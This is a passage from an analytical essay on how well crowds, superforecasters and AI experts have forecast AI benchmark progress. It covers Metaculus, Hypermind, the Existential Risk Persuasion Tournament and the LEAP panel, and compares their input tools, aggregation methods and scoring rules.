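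Cotra also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours and that she had gone higher in case progress had sped up. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it may be hard to judge how accurate her median was.

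The survey asks for the time horizon's doubling time in months, which some people find confusing. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a trader who expected 19 to 24 hours by December asked which doubling time that implied. Going from a record of 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours is a 3.94-fold increase. That is log₂ 3.94 ≈ 1.98 doublings in a year, or about six months per doubling. The trader had calculated 1.98 but wondered whether it meant a doubling time of less than three months, which would have turned a forecast of fairly slow progress into one of very fast progress.

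## Metaculus: the same benchmarks with a more flexible input tool

Metaculus users forecast the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU with a tool that let them draw more complicated curves than Hypermind's entrants could. Their median forecasts were closer to the results overall than Hypermind's. Most of the difference in accuracy came from the centre of the forecasts, which people on either site could place wherever they liked, so the more flexible tool is unlikely to explain most of it.

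### Drawing a curve on Metaculus

Metaculus announced in *Me-calculus* (2016) that users could forecast numbers and dates as well as yes/no events. Each user spread a fixed amount of probability over a range of values and earned more points for putting more of it on the value that occurred.

Metaculus used normal curves at first. With *Numerical question updates*, it switched to logistic curves, which look similar but have fatter tails. The fatter tails improve the score of a badly wrong forecast. For the earlier narrow curve, centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the switch raises the log score for a result of 90% from −15.9 to −7.3.

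The same update let question writers leave either end of the range open, so forecasters could assign probability to results beyond it. A benchmark scored from 0% to 100% needs closed ends if the range covers the whole scale. RE-Bench has no highest possible score, so an open upper end suits it better. An open upper end also suits questions about when something will happen, where the probability beyond the last date includes the chance that it never does.

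One curve was still often not enough, because users sometimes wanted a long tail or two peaks. Metaculus' *New feature* therefore let them combine up to five curves and weight each one. According to the Metaculus FAQ, users move one slider to set a curve's peak and others to change its shape.

People who submit forecasts by computer program have even more freedom. They send 201 points on a cumulative curve, which divides the range into 200 steps. According to Metaculus' documentation for programmers, each step must contain between 0.005% and 20% of the probability. On a scale from 0% to 100%, each step is half a percentage point wide. These rules limit how narrow a forecast can be, whereas Hypermind limited how wide it could be. A Metaculus forecaster with no idea what to expect could put 0.5% in every step.

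Metaculus has also added questions where forecasters draw one curve for the case where some event happens and another for the case where it doesn't (*Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*). An organiser could use this format to ask for next year's best MMLU score with and without a major new model, and ask separately how likely such a model is.

A flexible tool can still be hard to use. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* describes an experiment in which online workers reported distributions that the researchers had given them. The workers were faster and more accurate when they could click and drag the shape directly than with any of the other tools, including one similar to that of "the most popular crowd-forecasting website", presumably Metaculus. Because the workers had been given the distributions, their errors came from using the tools and not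 from ignorance of the subject. Some Metaculus curves may therefore differ from what the forecasters believe, even though the site lets them enter the right shape.

### Probably little change, possibly a jump

In July 2022 the MMLU record was 67.5%. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 75% chance that minor improvements would raise it to around 70% by the following June, and a 25% chance that a much stronger model would raise it to around 84%. On Metaculus she could enter a curve for each outcome and weight them 75% and 25%.

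A logistic curve with centre *m* and scale *s* gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^((*x* − *m*)/*s*)) to results above *x*. If her first curve has a scale of 1 point and her second a scale of 2, the probability of a score above 80% is

0.75/(1 + e^10) + 0.25/(1 + e^−2) ≈ 22%

The table compares her forecast with two attempts to express it as a single logistic curve. The wide curve has the same mean and standard deviation as her real forecast, about 73.5% and 6.5 points. The narrow curve is her first curve without the second.

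| Best MMLU score | Two curves | One wide curve | One narrow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 67.5% (impossible) | 6% | 16% | 8% |
| 67.5–75% | 69% | 44% | 92% |
| 75–80% | 3% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Above 80% | 22% | 14% | 0.005% |

The wide curve puts a quarter of its probability between 75% and 80%, where she thinks the score is very unlikely to land. The narrow curve gives the jump almost no probability. No symmetric curve can avoid both problems, because one wide enough to include the second peak also covers the middle.

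The actual result was 86.4%. Her two-curve forecast would have had a log score of 0.8, compared with −0.3 for the wide curve and −11.8 for the narrow one (about −4.6 after Metaculus adds its uniform layer). If the result had been 70%, with no jump, her forecast would have scored 2.9, compared with 3.2 for the narrow curve. Setting aside a quarter of her probability for a jump would have lowered her log score by only 0.3 in that case.

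As in the earlier MATH example, forcing these beliefs into one wide curve raises the median, here from 70.7% to 73.5%. The restriction to one curve is therefore a poor explanation for Hypermind's low median on MMLU.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

When a question opens, Metaculus hides the crowd forecast so that the earliest answers don't influence later ones too much. In March 2020, it set the threshold for revealing the forecast at ten forecasters. Once the forecast is revealed, users see it unless they turn it off in their settings. *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), a Metaculus question about RE-Bench, shows the crowd's median and quartiles in a table next to a column for the user's own.

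Users therefore have two numbers that could anchor them, the current score and the crowd's forecast. A comment on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* reports that Metaculus users strongly favor multiples of five and also like to enter the crowd's median, even when it isn't a multiple of five. Some may be copying the median and others may have reached it independently, but 60 forecasts on Metaculus probably contain less independent information than 60 private ones.

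Metaculus calculates the crowd forecast from each person's latest forecast, numbered from oldest (1) to newest. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 60 forecasters, the newest eight have about 46% of the total weight, and the oldest 40 have 19%.

This matters for Sanders's question about whether old forecasts lowered Hypermind's 2023 results. Outdated forecasts would have needed 30% to 40% of the weight to explain the low medians, according to the calculation for that contest. On Metaculus, they would have had less than that even if two thirds of the users had stopped paying attention. The site now also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it. For the MATH question, which was open for almost three years, this would be about 109 days.

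Until November 2024, Metaculus had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration and gave some users more weight than others. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary crowd forecast, so the adjustments and weighting made almost no difference that year.

### Steinhardt's ranking

After the June 2023 results, Steinhardt ranked the forecasts he had collected. He put Metaculus slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament, and Hypermind.

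The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been a little too high on MATH and a little too low on MMLU, with the larger miss on MMLU. Metaculus users had expected slightly more progress than he had, and he judged that they had done slightly better for that reason.

That judgement could easily be reversed. Steinhardt's medians missed by 3.4 points on MATH and 4.4 on MMLU, for a total of 7.8. The Metaculus medians missed by 4.4 points on MATH and between 3.4 and 4.4 on MMLU, for a total of 7.8 to 8.8. On this measure, Metaculus did no better than Steinhardt and perhaps a point worse. Hypermind's total was 19.4, mostly from MMLU.

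The MATH result also depended on a rule about training data. The record came from a paper in which researchers trained GPT-4 further on mathematical problems. A better method in the same paper for choosing among many attempted answers added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded it because it used training data that his rules didn't allow. With a looser rule, the result would have been close to 80%, so Metaculus's 74% would have been too low instead of too high, and Hypermind's median, which looked respectable on MATH, would have been about 16 points off.

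Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed the gain on MATH to the following changes, with rough sizes:

- training the solutions in a step-by-step format: 8 points
- a bigger model: 5 points
- a better balance between the model's size and its training data: 4 points
- more training data overall: 2 points
- less specialised mathematical training than Minerva had: −1 point

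These add up to 18 points, about one point less than the actual rise. He had foreseen most of these improvements, but had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. On MMLU he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger models. His forecasts are therefore less likely to have been lucky than the two results alone would suggest, although he assessed his own reasoning.

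For the tournament's 2024 forecasts, Steinhardt's yardstick was what Metaculus was predicting in August 2023, a median of 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. He then read off how much probability Metaculus gave to scores above each group's 95th percentile:

| Forecast for 2024 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no forecast compared |

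A group with a well-calibrated 95th percentile would have about 5% in each column. The experts came closer to 5% than the superforecasters, even though the experts' ranges were narrower, because their medians were higher.

The ranking included Metaculus but also used its 2023 forecast as the standard, so any group that disagreed with Metaculus was bound to look bad. Steinhardt defended this choice on the grounds that the 2023 forecast used a year of extra information and that Metaculus had done well the year before. On MATH, the Metaculus forecast turned out to be too cautious, if anything. The record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, just under the experts' 95th percentile of 95%.

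Timing doesn't explain the order either, since the groups at the bottom answered last and so had the most time to learn from new results.

The safest conclusion is that Metaculus did much better than Hypermind on MMLU. The order of the top two depends on how the forecasts are scored, and the middle of the ranking depends on a prediction of what another forecast would be.

### The AI Progress tournament

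A larger set of Metaculus forecasts comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Their time horizons ranged from six months to more than six years.

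Prieto checked for bias by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. If a crowd is calibrated, a tenth of the results land in the lowest tenth of its distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Results that cluster in the upper half mean the crowd underestimated progress. He reversed the scale for benchmarks that measure errors, where a lower number is better.

Across all the questions together, he found no evidence of bias. But this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out:

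| Type of question | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing hardware | Too high |
| Numbers of papers | Too high |
| Economic measures | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

Prieto noted that this would fit a world where AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its practical effects lag behind, but he doubted that the evidence was strong enough to support that conclusion. Several questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mostly for simulations rather than training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may also depend on when conferences take place. In the comments, Prieto attributed the largest errors in the hardware forecasts to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners, which temporarily raised the price of graphics chips.

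The forecasts weren't very accurate. Prieto's log score is zero for a forecast that does no better than spreading probability evenly over the range, and each additional point means twice the probability density at the result. The tournament's average was 0.701, about 1.6 times the density of an even spread. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, about 4.5 times the density of an even spread. Prieto suggested that the AI questions were harder or had attracted less effort, despite the prize money.

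Peter Muehlbacher, who works for Metaculus, thought this comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. He also objected to reading much into the finding that only 70% of forecasts beat an even spread. Even someone who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only when the sum is between 5 and 9, which happens two thirds of the time.

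Forecasts two years ahead scored about as well as those less than a year ahead. This is surprising, but the evidence is weak. Prieto's 95% interval for the effect of each additional unit of time runs from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit is a day, the interval includes changes of up to about 0.7 a year in either direction, as large as the average score. Questions with more forecasters didn't have better scores either, but nearly all had between 25 and 100, which may already be enough that adding more makes little difference.

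Prieto found that when a forecast was too high, the result fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only one in five of the results below the median would be expected to fall below the 10th percentile. The input tool let Metaculus users draw longer tails, and on these questions they evidently needed to. However, Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction, so the site's algorithm may have narrowed some forecasts after people entered them.

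In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a separate set of AI questions for a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average log score on 11 numerical questions was 1.766, which means they assigned about twice as much probability density to the actual results as the tournament crowd did. The people and the questions both differed, and 11 questions is a small sample. Still, such a large difference within one platform suggests that a gap between two platforms could come from something other than their sliders.

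Hypermind ran the tournament's questions at the same time, which could have provided a far better comparison of the two sites than MATH and MMLU do. Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts, and nobody seems to have published the comparison. With dozens of identically worded questions, an analyst could check whether Hypermind's curves were narrower than Metaculus's on the same dates. If they were narrower mainly on questions where Hypermind's maximum was low, that would be good evidence that the limit was responsible. The two sites had different forecasters, but that alone wouldn't explain why the difference appeared mainly on those questions.

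### Opposite biases from different questions

An analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021 found weak evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Two years later, Prieto found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the first analysis mixed many kinds of question.

Suppose benchmark results fall, on average, at the 60th percentile of the crowd's forecasts and all other results at the 40th. With 20 benchmark questions and 44 others, the overall average would be 46, which would suggest that the crowd expects too much. The average would rise to 54 with 44 benchmark questions and 20 others, suggesting that the crowd expects too little, even though the forecasters' beliefs could be exactly the same in both cases.

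The wording of questions can also skew the average. People tend to write yes/no questions about striking events, such as whether a company will release a certain kind of system by December. Most such events don't happen on schedule, so a crowd slightly too excited by the headlines will appear to overestimate AI. Questions about the best score on a benchmark don't have this bias, because the record can only rise and a single unexpected model can push it far beyond the forecast.

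Analysts can also introduce a bias by including only resolved questions. If forecasters predict when AI will reach a milestone, the question resolves early only if AI reaches it early, and the slow cases are left out because they are still open. This makes progress look faster relative to the forecasts, so it can't explain the 2021 result, and forecasters may have overestimated progress by more than it appeared. The bias has less effect on questions about a score on a fixed date, which resolve however fast AI improves.

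The analyses also used different forecasts. The 2021 analysis used the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, while Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction when the question closed. Forecasters had more information by then, so it is harder to explain his finding of low benchmark forecasts by saying that forecasters hadn't caught up with recent developments.

A later Metaculus review of every resolved AI question on the site, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numerical, found that forecasters did better on the numerical ones. This doesn't show that drawing a curve produces better forecasts, because the two groups contained different questions and needed different scoring methods.

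Muehlbacher asked Prieto how likely the crowd was to underestimate benchmark results again. Prieto was about 80% confident that it had underestimated them up to then, but he didn't assume this would continue, because other forecasters had probably learned from the experience, as he had. Muehlbacher then opened a Metaculus question where users forecast the average percentile of future benchmark results. He reminded them that anyone who expected an average far from the 50th percentile should also change their benchmark forecasts, which would remove the predicted bias if enough people did it.

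### More recent benchmark questions

The long-running MATH question closed in June 2025. Metaculus had planned to resolve it by the end of August but still had not done so in October. Barnett's MATH question, whose final median was nearly perfect, had resolved at the start of 2025.

Metaculus users draw wide curves when they are unsure. In October 2025, the site's forecast for the best score before 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had a median of 51.9%. The middle half of the distribution ran from 40.1% to 62.5%, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points if the curve is normal. The same calculation gives about 6.5 points for the Metaculus forecast on MATH for June 2023. Hypermind's crowd seems to have had a standard deviation of only about 6 points on MATH when the deadline was almost four years away. Some of the width on Metaculus may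 come from disagreement between users.

The few Metaculus users who answered AI Digest's questions on Cybench and FrontierMath drew a curve for each forecast, and their forecasts were far too low on both. They predicted 62.3% for Cybench, while AI Digest's own respondents, who typed in a number, gave a median of 62%. They predicted 14% for FrontierMath, close to the roughly 11% from AI Digest respondents who answered before o3. If the Metaculus forecasts also date from before o3, people with similar information gave nearly the same answers on two quite different tools, though some people may have used both.

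## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts and superforecasters compared

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI benchmarks through the same interface. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The groups used the same interface, so it probably didn't cause the gap between them, although it could have lowered both groups' forecasts.

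### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. But her table shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so she probably swapped the two numbers. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI catastrophes.

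Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then joined online teams, with separate teams for superforecasters and experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision, though everyone still submitted their own forecasts.

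For numerical questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains. One such question, reproduced in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, was how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A full answer therefore required fifteen numbers. Unlike a normal curve, five percentiles can describe a forecast with a long tail on one side.

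Paying for accuracy is difficult when nobody will know the answer until 2050 or 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions poorly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. Participants gave their own forecasts separately. The benchmark questions about 2024 didn't need reciprocal scoring, since the organisers could check the forecasts against real scores. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations.

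The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy, far more than Hypermind's average payout of about $80 per benchmark. It asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. At that minimum, someone who answered all 59 questions would have had 37 to 49 minutes for each, including revisions and reading other people's arguments. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. People with this workload could easily have missed a recent paper on AI and mathematics.

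### The probabilities given to the results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had given to four AI results. One was on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. For another, forecasters predicted when AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

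| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The benchmark figures are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did, because the probability of any exact score is close to zero. A calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, and both groups' figures were well below that.

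This measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because it never penalises a forecast for being too high. Someone who had predicted a perfect score on every benchmark would have given a 100% chance to scores at least as high as the real ones. The experts' lead is still fair, because even their forecasts were too low.

### Turning five quantiles into one probability

Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark score is 80% and her 95th is 90%. If AI then scores 85%, she had put the chance of a score at least that high between 5% and 25%. To get a single number, an analyst has to assume how she spread the probability between those two percentiles.

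The simplest assumption is that she spread it evenly. If *a* and *b* are the quantiles on either side of the result *x*, and she gave a chance *P*ₐ of exceeding *a* and *P*ᵦ of exceeding *b*, then

P(score ≥ *x*) = *P*ᵦ + (*P*ₐ − *P*ᵦ) × (*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

In this example, the answer is 5% + 20% × 5/10 = 15%.

The formula is less accurate when a forecast is uneven. The forecaster in the earlier MMLU example expected a score around 70% but saw a 25% chance of a jump to around 84%. Her 75th percentile would have been about 75.5% and her 95th about 86.8%. From these percentiles, the formula gives a 17% chance of a score above 80%, but she believed the chance was 22%. The error is fairly small because her quantiles on either side of the result limit how wrong the analyst can be.

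The assumed shape of the distribution matters far more beyond the last quantile. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance they gave to a score of at least 94.8%, the actual score at the start of 2025. Spreading the remaining 5% of probability evenly between 55% and 100% gives 0.6%. Assuming a normal distribution with a median of 30% gives about 0.001%, almost 600 times smaller. The analyst cannot tell from the superforecasters' answers which estimate is right.

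The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad has the same weakness. If it comes from the group's quantiles, it depends on how the first 5% is spread over time, because AI won gold before their 5th percentile, the earliest date they gave. If that date was the end of 2027, for example, spreading the 5% evenly from the end of the tournament gives a 2.6% chance of gold by July 2025, while a chance per month that grew steadily from zero gives 1.4%. The superforecasters clearly thought gold by 2025 was very unlikely, but the exact percentage means little.

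Asking for such small probabilities directly can cause other problems. The organisers also surveyed the public about human extinction, and a reader of the institute's announcement noticed that people's estimates were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but thought it would be smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and for experts, who mostly had settled views. Readers wanted to see it tested on both groups. The benchmark questions avoided the choice between odds and percentages because forecasters gave their answers as quantiles of the score.

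The experts' figure for MATH shows that the method can also matter in the middle of a forecast. Their median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The score that resolved Barnett's question was 94.8%. Those quantiles suggest that the chance of a score at least that high was little more than 5%, but the institute reports 21.4%.

The institute may have accepted a lower score because of an earlier deadline or stricter rules. If the experts' 75th percentile was halfway between 80% and 95%, the formula gives a 21.4% chance to scores of about 89% or more. Or the institute may have averaged the experts' individual probabilities. If 70% of the experts gave scores of 94.8% or more a 5% chance and the other 30% gave them a 60% chance, the average would be 21.5%, though the median would still be 5%. The first explanation seems more likely, because the second requires the experts to have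 been very divided.

Taking the median of each quantile also affects how wide a crowd forecast is. Suppose every expert gives a 90% interval 16 points wide, with centres spread evenly from 50% to 70%. The medians produce an interval from 52% to 68%, which is still 16 points wide, as if the experts all agreed. Averaging their probability curves would produce a wider forecast. An analyst could therefore find the same group overconfident using medians but reasonably calibrated using averaged curves.

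### Minerva and the superforecasters' first forecasts

Most superforecasters evidently didn't know about Minerva, which had scored 50.3%, when they gave a first-stage 95th percentile of 55%. Anyone who did know would have been absurdly confident to give that forecast, since it meant being 95% sure that the record would rise by less than 5 points by 2024. Starting from the old record of 6.9%, the same forecast allowed for a rise of 48 points, which is not especially cautious.

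In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt sees the superforecasters' forecast as a sign of poor intuitions about AI, since they had failed to predict Minerva, though he allows that some may have run out of time. His criticism has merit, because they gave a score above 50% by 2024 only slightly more than a 5% chance, and Minerva passed 50% in 2022. But Minerva was a single jump, and Hypermind's crowd had missed it too. The AI experts' first forecasts were not nearly as low, perhaps simply because they had heard about Minerva before they answered.

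By the final stage, the superforecasters expected much higher scores. Steinhardt's comparison with the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 implies that their 95th percentile for MATH had risen by at least 33 points, to between 88.9% and 95%. Their final 95th percentile for MMLU was about 90%.

Participants shared information about past mistakes. In the later stage, one cited Steinhardt's review of the Hypermind crowd's inaccurate forecast for the MATH benchmark and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". But the later forecasts came months after the first ones, and participants could have read about Minerva on their own, so the rise in forecasts doesn't measure how persuasive the teams were.

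Debate changed few participants' minds about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others. Participants' recollections suggest some reasons. One described hastily written notes and a team of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames. He said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Another had wanted to set up calls because he doubted that such complicated disagreements could be worked through in comment threads.

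An organiser could have prevented much of the superforecasters' first-stage error by sending everyone the latest benchmark score before the deadline, because a score is much easier to pass on than an argument about extinction.

### All 38 resolved questions

The superforecasters made larger errors on AI but were no less accurate overall. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (apparently counting each date as a separate question). The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which were 0.18 standard deviations apart, or about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the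 median participant.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This result is weak evidence about forecasting benchmarks, because the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The record score on MATH rose quickly, so the two rules give very different forecasts. Predicting no change from Minerva's score would have been 44.5 points below the 94.8% that resolved Barnett's question. At Steinhardt's estimated rate of 34.8 points a year, the trend would have reached 100% before the end of 2023, so a trend rule capped at 100% would have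 been 5.2 points too high. The experts' median was 14.8 points too low.

The trend rule's advantage depends on which score the institute accepted and when the trend was calculated. If the institute accepted a score of about 89%, the capped trend would have been 11 points too high and the experts only 9 too low. An analyst who calculated the trend in mid-June, before Minerva, would have seen a record of around 7% that had barely moved. The rule predicts no better than the superforecasters did if its user starts from the same outdated score.

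Climate questions help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

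### Why the experts were closer on AI

The experts' better awareness of recent results explains much of the first-stage gap on MATH, but it explains the final gap less well. The superforecasters had greatly raised their forecasts by then. The institute's 9.3% evidently reflects those later forecasts, because the first-stage forecasts gave only a 5% chance to any score above 55%. The experts were also ahead on reading comprehension and the Olympiad, and Minerva's MATH score is not direct evidence about either.

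Deeper knowledge could explain the remaining gap. Someone who understands why a new model scored 50% can judge which further improvements would be easy to make, as Steinhardt's group did in July 2022. Some evidence suggests that superforecasters lacked this kind of knowledge. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the tournament's 2024 forecast for the most expensive training run had already proved inaccurate. The highest amount spent so far can't fall, so a forecast that was wrong this early must have been too low. A forecaster who underestimates spending on training will probably underestimate benchmark scores too.

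However, the climate results suggest that specialists may generally expect their own field to advance quickly. This would have made AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters because AI did advance quickly, and climate experts less accurate because green technology didn't. The AI and climate experts were different people with different evidence, and two fields are too few to establish a general tendency. But an analyst who looked only at AI could easily conclude that the experts knew more, when they may only have been more optimistic.

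Self-selection may also have affected the experts' forecasts. The call for participants invited people to nominate themselves, even if they were unsure whether they qualified. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Readers of the institute's announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have followed AI unusually closely or expected it to advance unusually fast, so their forecasts don't show what a typical AI researcher would have predicted.

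The organisers compared the participants most and least concerned about AI risk and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-term indicators. This is evidence against the idea that worry about AI drove the benchmark forecasts, because the two groups should have disagreed more if worried people had systematically given higher forecasts for AI progress. The experts could still have been unusual in some other way, such as how much they read about new models.

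The four results also provide less evidence than four independent results would, because all of them depended largely on advances in language models. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would make the whole set about 65 times more likely on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is only about 2 to 4, which is weak evidence that the experts would also be more accurate next time.

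The same uncertainty affects how badly each group appears to have done. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 4% chance of seeing all four results be at least as surprising as the experts' least surprising one. For the superforecasters, the equivalent chance is 0.2%. If the four results were perfectly correlated, these chances would rise to about 44% and 20%. So the experts' record is quite compatible with good calibration and one stretch of unexpectedly fast progress. The superforecasters' record is harder to explain this way, but it still isn't conclusive evidence of poor calibration.

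More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by then. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99/91, or about 1.09, and hardly help to decide which group understood AI better.

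## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: disputes over wording and early results

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gets a new set of questions about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Critics soon noticed that the institute had reported the answers to one question as if it had asked a different one. By May 2026, AI systems had already passed or nearly reached the experts' median forecasts on two benchmark questions about 2026.

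### Who answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, or rounds of questions. At least one wave was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Fewer people answer any single wave. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

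Experts with certain views were more likely to accept the invitation. About 28% of those who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, while 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18%. The institute weights the answers to match the group it invited, and says the weighting hardly changes the results. But weighting can only correct for traits the institute recorded, and it didn't record how closely each expert follows new models.

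Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and both groups can win prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Several panelists skip questions because they have inside information, as Sanders did on Hypermind.

Panelists can answer the same question again later, which one-off contests don't allow. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who took part can't explain these increases. However, 15% of participants raised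 their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, so much of the movement in individual answers may be noise.

### A question about FrontierMath

In the first wave, the institute asked for forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The form described the benchmark and gave the current score, 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had reached by April 2025. It also gave another OpenAI model's results by difficulty: 15.6% on the easiest problems, 6.8% on the middle group and 5.8% on the hardest. The question excluded a fourth group of even harder problems that Epoch AI was adding.

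For each date, respondents gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles by typing them or dragging points on a chart. The form accepted any three values between 0% and 100% in ascending order, so unlike Hypermind's, it didn't limit the width of a forecast. The institute later raised any forecast below 19% to 19%.

However, respondents gave only three quartiles, so they couldn't report the tails of their forecasts, such as a 10% chance of a jump to 95%. To get a full distribution, the institute fits a beta curve, a flexible shape for quantities with a minimum and maximum, and warns that the result is less reliable in the tails. Participants in the earlier tournament had also given their 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes a surprising result easier to assess.

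The institute scores these forecasts with a rule that penalises errors in the two directions differently. If *f* is the forecast for quantile *q* and *x* is the outcome, the penalty is

*q*(*x* − *f*) if *x* is at or above *f*, and (1 − *q*)(*f* − *x*) if *x* is below *f*.

Suppose a forecaster gives quartiles of 55%, 75% and 90%, and the score turns out to be 95%. Her penalties are 0.25 × 40 = 10, 0.5 × 20 = 10 and 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, for a total of 23.75.

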